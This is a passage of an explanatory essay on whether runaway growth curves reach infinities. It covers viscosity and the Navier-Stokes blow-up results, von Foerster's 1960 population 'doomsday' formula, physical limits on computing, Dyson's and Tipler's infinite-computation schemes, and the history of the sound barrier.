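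Resistance may remove the infinity without causing a plateau. Suppose coordination overhead divides the growth rate by 1 + cx. Once x is far above a million, growth settles into an exponential that doubles every 22 seconds. A fixed generation time also removes the infinity without setting a ceiling.

### Friction at resonance, viscosity in a wave

In some physical systems, simple drag is enough to remove the infinity, and Benford may have had these in mind. One example is a mass on a spring, pushed in time with its natural frequency. Without friction, the textbook formula for the size of the swing has a zero denominator at that frequency, so it gives an infinite swing. Reaching it would take forever, since each push adds the same amount. If there is friction equal to b times the speed, the swing levels off at F/(bω), where F is the force of the push and ω is 2π times the number of pushes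 per second.

Linear drag is enough here because the driving force stays the same however wide the swing becomes, while friction grows with the swing until it balances that force. The final amplitude is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient, so a hundredth of the friction coefficient means a hundred times the swing. A finite amplitude can still be destructive, as when a singer's note shatters a wine glass.

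Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, has a harder job. Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional simplification of fluid flow, shows how it copes:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂<sup>2</sup>u/∂x<sup>2</sup>

Here u is the speed of the fluid at position x, and ν is the viscosity. Where fast fluid follows slow fluid, the fast fluid catches up, and the front between them steepens. Without viscosity, the steepness s of the front obeys ds/dt = s<sup>2</sup>, the same equation as before, so s becomes infinite in a finite time.

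Viscosity evens out the speeds of neighbouring bits of fluid, and it works faster the closer together they are. Suppose the speed changes by 2a across the front. A front of steepness s is then roughly a/s wide, and viscosity flattens it at a rate of about νs divided by the square of the width, which comes to νs<sup>3</sup>/a<sup>2</sup>. The steepness therefore behaves roughly like this:

ds/dt = s<sup>2</sup> − (ν/a<sup>2</sup>)s<sup>3</sup>

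This is the cubic resistance again, with c equal to ν/a<sup>2</sup>. The steepness therefore levels off near a<sup>2</sup>/ν, though the exact solution for a steady front gives half that value. The steepness stays finite however small the viscosity is, but halving the viscosity doubles it. A similar balance operates in a strong shock wave in air, which is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

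The argument depends on <i>a</i> staying bounded. It does in Burgers' equation, because no part of the fluid ever moves faster than the fastest part did at the start. In three dimensions, a whirl that narrows can spin faster, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. If <i>a</i> rises while the whirl shrinks, ν/<i>a</i><sup>2</sup> falls, and the resistance weakens just when the flow is becoming extreme.

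### Does viscosity always win?

The Navier-Stokes equations describe real fluids in three dimensions, and for about 90 years nobody could prove whether viscosity always prevents a singularity in them. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the question is whether an incompressible fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians proved decades ago that the flow stays smooth in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the main thing they can put a limit on is the total energy, and that limit doesn't rule out a flow concentrating into ever smaller and faster whirls.

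On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning they develop a singularity in finite time. The proof, produced by an internal AI system, appears in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The fluid starts at rest and an outside force stirs it. The force stays smooth even at the moment the fluid's speed becomes infinite, so the infinity doesn't come from an infinite push. Clay's formulation allows such a force in two of its four versions of the problem. According to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), OpenAI claims those two versions, at every fixed viscosity.

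Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since rewritten the argument for human readers. Their paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), constructs a swirling flow that collapses towards a point. As the flow collapses, its speed rises very slightly faster than the inverse of its width, and the time left before blowup falls as the square of the width. These exponents imply that the viscous resistance grows in proportion to the drive throughout the collapse but never overtakes it, like a resistance of 0.99x<sup>2</sup> against a drive of x<sup>2</sup>.

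This collapsing flow doesn't quite satisfy the equations, because it needs extra transport of momentum that it cannot supply. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) adds small, rapid ripples to supply it. The surrounding flow first amplifies each ripple, and then viscosity damps it out, but the fluid still blows up. Further corrections shrink the remaining mismatch until it is smooth, and that remainder is the outside force.

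OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on 22 September that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to read.

Then Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code and found that they do not match. In one lemma, for example, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives where the code needs five, and elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but argue that it cannot show whether the written proof is correct, and they make no claim about that themselves. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct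 proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Lei and Ren's preprint bears on the gap that Bastounis and colleagues left, because it follows the written proof and reaches the same theorem. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians. The forced blow-up has not been through that process, but it looks very likely to stand because the theorem has been machine-checked and the argument independently reconstructed.

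The version without an outside force is less settled. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that blow-up occurs there too. They had not yet released numerical data that one key step needs, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* found no report of a check by anyone outside the team.

If the forced result holds, Benford's claim needs amending even in physics. Viscosity, the resistive term in real fluids, acts everywhere and all the time, yet it would not always prevent a singularity in the equations. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that a stronger form of viscosity, which rises more steeply as the whirls shrink, would always prevent one. So some resistive term will prevent a singularity, as Benford said, but not necessarily the one that real fluids have. Real water would still not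 reach infinite speed. It is made of molecules, but the equations treat it as continuous, so they would stop describing it before that point.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Human population once followed a curve with an infinity in it, and did so for long enough to make a proper test. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* entitled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years and found that a hyperbola fitted them well:

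N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup>/(2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The data could not fix even the year, and von Foerster would have turned 115 that day, so the precision was presumably a joke. The paper did warn, though, that "Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve. They will be squeezed to death." *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) points out that von Foerster and his coauthors never claimed the population would become infinite; they expected the crush to end the process first.

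Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that might explain why population would grow like this. Its two main assumptions are that more people produce more ideas, and that better technology always increases the population rather than making people richer. Together they make population growth proportional to the square of the population, which is dx/dt = x<sup>2</sup> with a different constant. The exponent of 0.99 in von Foerster's formula corresponds to a power of about 2.01, close to the 2 in Kremer's model.

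The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Thirty years after publication, the forecast was about 5 per cent too low. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s the forecast did better than many demographers' projections. Forty years after publication it was 12 per cent too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

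Sandberg dates the departure from the curve to the 1970s, and IBTimes UK dates it to around 1993. Both dates make sense, because the first refers to the growth rate and the second to the total population. On the hyperbola, the percentage growth rate must keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.1 in 1980 and 2.9 in 1993. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then declined, so by the late 1970s it was slower than the formula required. But the population had been above the curve, and the curve did not catch up until the early 1990s. Someone who compared only the totals would therefore have missed the model's failure for some 15 years.

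Kremer's second assumption failed as people became richer and had fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The drive behind population growth weakened, partly because of the technology that was supposed to strengthen it. This is an odd sort of resistive term, since the obvious candidates, famine and overcrowding, would have slowed growth more as the population rose.

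Modellers who did include resistance still had to guess which kind. In a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera, which Sandberg summarizes, the outcome depends on which limit comes first. If resources run short, the population levels off and probably declines. If recycling comes in time, hyperbolic growth continues until it meets another limit. If the population becomes very large while resources last, growth becomes doubly exponential, as in the A log A case, which is extremely fast but never infinite. Taagepera also noted that a model with no infinity can still pass through crises, in which it switches very quickly from one mode of growth to another. Population growth actually slowed because birth rates fell, which is not one of the limits in this model.

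Sandberg also reports a suggestion by the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen for how the larger pattern could still hold. Parents who have fewer children invest more in each, so growth might continue through technology and skill even as the number of people levels off. That may be true, but the model predicted population, and growth in something else would not make that prediction correct.

TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* puts the population at about 8.3 billion when the date arrived. The formula's value for a year earlier was 179 billion. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* reports that the United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. If so, it will level off at about three and a half times its 1960 level. The cubic equation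 with c at one millionth levelled off at a million times its starting level. Both processes fit a hyperbola at first, but resistance kept them finite.

### How much can a model with an infinity get right?

Nagy and colleagues thought that writers on the technological singularity had been too quick to dismiss models of this kind. They examined six long-run trends in the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century, and found that progress was faster than exponential in all six. They took a hyperbola as a sign that the process must change before the date of the infinity, and called this change a phase transition, like water turning to ice. They seem right that the process must change, but the change need not be dramatic. Population growth, for example, slowed over several decades, without any single moment at which the rules changed.

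Ord defends hyperbolic models on more modest grounds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He argues that a hyperbola succeeds if it fits a substantial part of the real curve better than equally simple alternatives, even if it fails later. Because a hyperbola climbs so much faster than an exponential, he expects it to fail sooner, though not necessarily at a lower level.

The cubic equation shows how strong this defence can be. With c at one millionth, the growth rate stays within 1 per cent of the rate without resistance until x has risen ten-thousandfold, when the predicted infinity is less than an hour away. The population hyperbola did far less well. It fitted for 2,000 years, but the population rose only about thirtyfold in that time, and the fit broke down more than three decades before the predicted infinity. Ord's point therefore holds in principle, but how useful it is depends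 on when the resistance becomes strong, and we can't tell that from a good fit to the early data.

Sandberg discusses a reading in which the resistance is part of the definition of a singularity. Suppose that there is only a finite amount of useful knowledge, K, and that new discoveries get harder as the remaining stock shrinks. Knowledge X then follows the logistic equation:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

At first X grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest at the inflexion point, where X is half of K, and then slows as X approaches K. On this reading, the singularity is the inflexion point, the middle of a short transition from knowing very little to knowing nearly everything. X rises from 10 to 90 per cent of K in about 6.3 times the original doubling time, or 63 years if knowledge had been doubling every ten years.

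The logistic curve never becomes infinite, but its percentage growth rate falls from the start, so it cannot describe a period when that rate rises. The cubic equation can describe such a period, and it also has an inflexion point, at two-thirds of its plateau. An observer early on either curve has little chance of working out how high it will go. When x has reached 1,000 in the cubic equation, raising the plateau from a million to a billion changes the growth rate by only one part in a thousand.

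## What limits does physics set, and how far away are they?

The early part of a growth curve is a poor guide to its final height, but physics sets some limits that don't depend on the curve. They follow from a machine's energy, its size and the speed of light. Benford said that even a superintelligence would have to obey them, but how much they matter depends on how far they are beyond present machines.

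### Energy and the speed of computing

A computer performs an operation by changing from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated quantum system with average energy E needs at least this long to make such a change:

t = h/4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. In quantum mechanics, the system's state is a combination of energy levels, and the component at each level oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system reaches a state fully distinguishable from the original when the components are far enough out of phase for the overlap between the two states to be zero. If the average energy is low, the components move out of phase slowly. Margolus and Levitin used the inequality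 cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0, to show that the overlap cannot reach zero before time h/4E.

A system that flips back and forth between two states can therefore make 4E/h changes a second. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can make only half as many, about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> a second for each joule. Dividing the energy among many processors slows each one down and leaves the total rate the same.

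The theorem limits changes of state, and many physicists assumed that it limits computing in the same way. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a counterexample. His design spreads a calculation over a wave that covers many stages at once. As the wave moves, the machine carries out any number of logic operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the operations still happen in the right order. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not cap the speed of computing, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats the point.

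This doesn't make unlimited speed possible. At a fixed energy, the design becomes arbitrarily fast only if the forces between its parts become arbitrarily strong, and nobody knows whether it would tolerate errors. Jordan also pointed out that speed is still limited if we assume a maximum density of components and a maximum signal speed. Atoms in a solid are about 0.2 nanometres apart, and light covers that distance in about 7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds, so neighbouring atoms can exchange signals roughly 10<sup>18</sup> times a second at most. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, so the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter is about 10<sup>43</sup> operations a second, without any assumption about energy.

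### How much information a region can hold

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system of radius R and total energy E can hold no more than this many bits:

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. The limit is about 4 million bits for a hydrogen atom, according to *Genesis*, and about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits for a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere.

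*How does the entropy/information bound work?* (Bekenstein, 2008) applies the bound only to complete systems whose own gravity is weak. The system must be complete because the fields inside a box, counted without its walls, can have negative energy, and the formula then fails. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes this case and adds that counting everything makes the system's radius hard to define. Physicists widely accept Horacio Casini's proof of a related bound, which concerns how well anyone could distinguish the contents of a region from empty space. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) argues that even this version does not quite capture Bekenstein's idea of a limit on information. The details remain in dispute, but real memory chips are too far below the bound for the dispute to matter to them in practice.

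### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in *Nature* in 2000, asked what these limits allow for a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. By E = mc<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. Multiplying by 4/h gives 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. (This is the rate for flipping between two states, so a long sequence of different states would halve it.)

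Lloyd estimated the memory by supposing that all this energy took the form of radiation and counting the states it could be in. He got about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, far below Bekenstein's limit. The radiation would have a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin, and he compared it to a thermonuclear explosion.

Nobody knows how to meet the conditions for such a machine:

- It must turn all of its mass into usable energy. Even a hydrogen bomb converts less than 1 per cent of the mass of its fuel.
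- Something must contain it. The radiation would push outwards with about a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun.
- Its operator must control its exact state and shield it from every outside disturbance. Lloyd assumed that this is possible in principle but wrote that it is "certainly not possible in current practice".
- It may make at most one error in about 10 billion operations. To remove even those errors, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output, through the surface of a one-litre box.

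Lloyd also considered compressing the kilogram into a black hole. It would compute at the same rate but hold only about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, and it would evaporate in about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not yet have, to know whether a black hole can compute at all.

His more modest design stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. That avoids the explosion, but nobody can control 10<sup>25</sup> nuclei individually. Moving data in and out would also be slow. At a trillion bits a second, reading even 10<sup>23</sup> bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years.

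### Present chips and the brain

NVIDIA rates Rubin, its current AI chip, at 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations a second on four-bit numbers, the least precise kind in common use. Lloyd's computer is nominally about 10<sup>34</sup> times as fast. One arithmetic operation takes at least several dozen elementary logic operations, but correcting for that narrows the gap by only about two of the 34 orders of magnitude.

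Estimates of how many operations the brain performs each second vary because researchers disagree about what to count as an operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reports a range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, on about 20 watts. *More than MACs* (2025) counts only signals that cross synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and estimates 3.5 to 35 trillion a second per watt, or at most 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> a second for a 20-watt brain.

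| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, synaptic signals only | 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Human brain, broader counts | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| One Rubin chip, four-bit arithmetic | 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter | about 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Lloyd's kilogram turned into energy | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> |

One Rubin chip therefore exceeds most of these estimates for the brain, though it uses more than a hundred times as much power as the brain does. This doesn't make the chip as intelligent as a person, because operations on four-bit numbers aren't equivalent to events in nerve cells. Sharma uses the brain only as a rough unit.

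### A ceiling for the chips we know how to make

Lloyd's figures give little idea of what engineers could do with silicon. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the least energy that a chip could spend on switching transistors and charging the wires between them, using CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all current processors. Sending one bit through the wires across a present chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10<sup>−15</sup> joules), while a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 150. The energy lost to current leaking through idle transistors is negligible by comparison.

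Ho and colleagues gave each uncertain quantity, such as the voltage or the length of the wires, a plausible range and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. They calculated that this is 207 times as efficient as the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time. If the efficiency of graphics chips kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, they would reach this efficiency in about 21 years, in the mid-2040s.

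NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin chips imply 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> four-bit operations per joule, so a factor of about 340 remains. This is a larger gap than for the older H100, partly because the data centre's power includes cooling and networking, which the H100 figure leaves out. Another reason is that Ho and colleagues assumed four-bit arithmetic to be 16 times as efficient as 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Rubin performs only about nine times as many four-bit operations as 16-bit ones.

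*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS much higher, at around 100 femtojoules an operation, and cites Ho and colleagues in support. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is about 0.2 femtojoules for a four-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. The Rubin data centre already uses about 70 femtojoules for each four-bit operation, so 100 cannot be the minimum at that precision.

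Even the lower floor applies only to conventional digital circuits. Ho and colleagues excluded optical and analogue computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which can in principle recover most of the energy they use.

A limit on operations per joule caps total computing only if energy is limited too. Sharma puts humanity's energy use at about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, of which data centres use roughly 0.24 per cent. If 1 per cent of the total went to chips at the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated, those chips would perform about 10<sup>27</sup> four-bit operations a second. Using the middle of Sharma's range for the brain, that is about 11 brains' worth for every living person. Physical law therefore allows raw computing power far above the human level, even if nobody invents a new kind of hardware, though this calculation doesn't show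 how much intelligence that computing power would produce.

### The speed of light

Signal delays limit how quickly the parts of a large computer can work together. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit could flip about 10 billion times while light crossed the box. A signal would need at least 42 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, whereas a fast nerve signal can cross a human brain in a few milliseconds. The planet-sized computer could do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but signals could make only about 12 round trips a second between its far sides. Putting the parts closer together shortens the delay, and Vinge once speculated that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star for its higher data rates.

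Light also limits how fast a civilisation can acquire matter and energy. If it spreads in all directions at light speed, after t years it has reached a volume of

V = (4/3)πc<sup>3</sup>t<sup>3</sup>

This volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which falls below 2 per cent a year after 150 years and to 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years. Anything that grows at a constant percentage rate will eventually exceed it. At 2 per cent a year, output multiplies by about 10<sup>86</sup> in 10,000 years, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. An economy therefore cannot keep using 2 per cent more material every year for nearly that long.

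Growth doesn't have to use more material, because people can find more valuable arrangements for the same atoms. A computer chip is worth far more than the sand that supplied its silicon. But to reach 10<sup>86</sup> times today's output with 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, each atom would have to produce, on average, a million times the output of today's entire world economy.

If the value comes from computing, we can test the reply against physical limits. Sharma's estimates imply that the world's AI hardware performed between about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second in 2024. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) gives a maximum rate for all the matter that light could have reached since the universe began, roughly ρc<sup>2</sup> × c<sup>3</sup>t<sup>3</sup>/ħ, where ρ is the density of matter and t is the age of the universe. Using the critical density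 of cosmology for ρ, which is generous, gives about 10<sup>103</sup> operations a second. Computing would pass this limit in about 9,500 years if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and in about 270 years if it doubled every year. In practice, growth would have to slow much sooner, since even after 9,500 years nobody could have travelled beyond a small part of our own galaxy.

Even if value doesn't depend on computing, the value possible in a finite region with finite energy may be limited. Bekenstein's bound suggests that such a region has a finite number of distinguishable states. If so, any fixed scale of value has a highest score for that region, and value there can't grow forever. That score could be astronomically large, since physics doesn't rule out people coming to care vastly more about some arrangements of atoms than about any we have now.

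Even growth as the cube of time would end, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and distant galaxies are receding from us ever faster. In the standard cosmological model, a traveller leaving today at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 17 billion light years away. The region within that distance is about 5 per cent of the observable universe by volume.

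### Could anything be infinite?

A limit on operations per second still allows an infinite total if the computing never stops. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could think an unlimited number of thoughts with a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a creature's rate of thought and the energy each thought uses are both proportional to its temperature, so the power it uses is proportional to the square of its temperature.

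Suppose such a creature lives in stages, each three times as long as the last and at half the temperature. It thinks half as fast for three times as long, so each stage contains 1.5 times as many thoughts as the one before. Its power use falls to a quarter, so each stage takes three-quarters as much energy as the one before. Over endless stages, the creature has infinitely many thoughts but uses only four times the energy of the first stage. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on less energy than the Sun radiates in a day.

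Dyson himself noticed that a very cold creature cannot radiate heat as quickly as its thinking produces it, because its maximum rate of radiation falls with the cube of its temperature. His solution was for the creature to hibernate for longer and longer periods, so that the waste heat could escape.

Dyson also assumed that the universe would go on cooling without limit. In 1998, two teams of astronomers reported that cosmic expansion is accelerating. *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000), by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, applies this finding to Dyson's argument. If the acceleration continues unchanged, a civilisation is surrounded by a horizon beyond which it can never collect anything, so its energy supply is finite. The horizon also gives off extremely faint radiation, at about 2 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, and the civilisation cannot stay colder than that without using energy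 to cool itself. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling, and a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

That number is very large. If erasing a bit uses the theoretical minimum energy at that temperature, the energy in all the ordinary matter of the Milky Way would be enough for roughly 10<sup>111</sup> erasures. This limit doesn't apply to a perfectly reversible computer, which erases nothing, but its memory would still be limited. Jordan cites a maximum of about 10<sup>69</sup> bits for each square metre of a region's surface, which comes to somewhat more than 10<sup>122</sup> bits for everything inside the horizon. A computer with finite memory has finitely many states, so it can run forever only by repeating itself.

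Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's scheme would fail even if the expansion of the universe were not accelerating. One reason they gave was that a hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and waking up infinitely often would take infinite energy. Dyson replied that their objections hold for life that stores information digitally, but that an analogue form of life might survive if the expansion did not accelerate.

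The case against Dyson is therefore strongest if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant, which cosmologists have not settled. In 2024 and 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, produced hints that dark energy is weakening, but they fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If dark energy faded completely, the lower limit on temperature might disappear, and the argument about alarm clocks and analogue life would matter again.

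Frank Tipler's Omega Point needs a bigger change, because it requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse. Tipler reasoned that the universe would collapse at different speeds in different directions, creating temperature differences that life could use for energy. These differences would grow without limit as the end approached. Computing would speed up with the energy supply, so infinitely many operations could fit into the finite time remaining. By the Margolus-Levitin rate, that requires the available energy to rise at least roughly in inverse proportion to the time left. The energy of radiation in a collapsing universe does rise without limit, so the idea isn't absurd on its face.

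But Tipler's proposal also requires life to steer the collapse of the universe and to keep computing at densities where no tested theory applies. Bekenstein's bound can't settle whether this is possible, since it covers only systems with weak gravity. The main objection is that the universe shows no sign of collapsing. Tipler later suggested that life could stop the universe's expansion from accelerating by annihilating ordinary matter on a vast scale. There is no evidence that this would work, and even weakening dark energy would not by itself cause a collapse.

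Other proposals don't need the universe to end. One is a machine that would take one second over its first step, half a second over the next, then a quarter, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds, and could answer questions that no ordinary computer can answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop. But the shorter a step is, the more energy it needs and the smaller the machine must be for a signal to cross it in time. At around the 144th step, the machine would hold so much energy in so small a space that it would collapse into a black hole.

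In the idealised equations of general relativity, a user who falls into a rotating black hole can receive the results of an infinitely long calculation from a computer outside, after a finite time by his own watch. But the incoming signals would reach him with unlimited energy, which would probably destroy him. The computer would also need to run forever, so it would have the same problems as Dyson's scheme.

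Vinge did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or compute with infinite numbers. He put such feats in "a different category of progress" from his singularity, though he added that they no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him.

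## Which barriers turned out to be mistakes, and how can one tell?

Vinge told Benford that some barriers may be misconceptions, but gave no examples. Most people would cite the sound barrier. Before Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound on 14 October 1947, few experts had said it was impossible for an aeroplane to do so, contrary to the popular story. Several other famous barriers also began as weaker claims than their reputation suggests.

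### The sound barrier

In 1935 the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton showed a reporter a graph of the drag on a wing and said it "shoots up like a barrier" near the speed of sound. The next morning's newspapers wrote of "the sound barrier", and the public came to believe that aeroplanes could never pass it. Anderson adds in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* that most engineers knew this was false. In 1887 Ernst Mach had published a photograph of a supersonic bullet, and the theory of shock waves had been worked out by 1908.

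One engineer, H. E. Wimperis, president of the Royal Aeronautical Society, did sound definite when he spoke in 1937 of "Nature's unclimbable fence". *Speed in the Air*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past, opens by giving 600 miles an hour as the limit for any aeroplane carrying a person, but later quotes his conclusion that level flight would stay below 600 "with the present type of engine".

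Wimperis's reasoning was sound. Air moves out of the way of an aeroplane because pressure waves travel ahead of it at the speed of sound. An aeroplane that approaches that speed runs into air that has not yet started to move aside, so it creates shock waves and loses energy as heat. He estimated that it would need about 2,000 horsepower for every ton of weight, and an engine of that power weighed a ton by itself.

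Even the estimate was about right. Yeager's X-1 weighed about five and a half tons with full tanks. At his top speed of 700 miles an hour, the engine's full thrust of 6,000 pounds was equivalent to about 11,000 horsepower, or 2,000 per ton. But the engine was a rocket that weighed only a few hundred pounds, though it could burn all its fuel in a few minutes. Wimperis had stated the premise that failed, but the newspaper left it out of its first sentence.

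The idea of an absolute barrier had another source. Young (1997), in *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight*, writes that calculations seemed to show drag becoming infinite at Mach 1, the speed of sound. Such infinities come from linearised theory, which simplifies the equations of airflow by assuming that the aeroplane disturbs the air only slightly. Below the speed of sound, it leads to the Prandtl-Glauert rule:

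C<sub>L</sub> = C<sub>L0</sub>/√(1 − M<sup>2</sup>)

Here M is the Mach number, the aeroplane's speed divided by the speed of sound. C<sub>L</sub> is the wing's lift coefficient, which is its lift adjusted for its size, its speed and the density of the air. C<sub>L0</sub> is the value the coefficient would have if air could not be compressed. The rule multiplies C<sub>L0</sub> by 1.67 at Mach 0.8, by 7.1 at Mach 0.99, and by infinity at Mach 1. *Linearized Subsonic Flow* calls the infinite value "an impossible result" and says the rule is accurate only up to about Mach 0.8.

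The same theory gives no extra drag below Mach 1, but it predicts infinite drag as speed falls to Mach 1 from above. In Jakob Ackeret's linearised theory of supersonic flight, a thin flat wing tilted at a small angle α has a drag coefficient of 4α<sup>2</sup>/√(M<sup>2</sup> − 1), which goes to infinity as M falls to 1. From either side, the theory assumes a small disturbance but predicts an infinite one at Mach 1, so it stops applying before that speed is reached. Captain Walter Diehl of the US Navy called the barrier "just a steep hill". The real drag coefficient rises steeply near Mach 1 and then, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, falls once supersonic flow is established.

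Nobody knew how steep it was, because the theory failed between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.2, and in that range shock waves bounced off the walls of wind tunnels and ruined the measurements. Engineers also had good reason to be afraid. In November 1941 the test pilot Ralph Virden died when shock waves made his P-38 fighter uncontrollable and it failed to come out of a dive. According to Young, many aerodynamicists thought that turbulent flow might damage an aircraft's structure. Yet in 1943 an American general asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán whether anyone could build an aircraft that flew at Mach 1.5. After a few days' thought, von Kármán said yes and supplied a preliminary design.

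Experts did make a clear mistake about a smaller matter. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs, of the US government's aeronautical laboratory at Langley, saw shock waves in a wind tunnel. The laboratory's leading theorist, Theodore Theodorsen, dismissed them as an optical illusion because the air in the tunnel was moving slower than sound. But air speeds up as it passes round an object, so it can exceed the speed of sound there even when the main stream does not.

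The sound barrier has been very effective as a source of resistance, because drag still rises steeply near the speed of sound. Most airliners cruise between about Mach 0.78 and Mach 0.85 because going faster burns too much fuel. Concorde, the best-known exception, retired in 2003.

### The energy of a computing step

In a 1949 lecture, von Neumann said that a computer must turn a minimum amount of energy into heat "per elementary act of information". The IBM physicist Charles Bennett quotes the remark in a 1982 review as typical of early thinking. The minimum was kT ln 2, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

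The remark gained much of its authority later. Landauer (1994) notes in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* that Arthur Burks credited von Neumann with the idea nine years after von Neumann's death. By then, Landauer had already published a paper that narrowed the claim. Other writers cited a well-known book by the physicist Léon Brillouin, which, according to Landauer, never discusses the logical operations of a computer.

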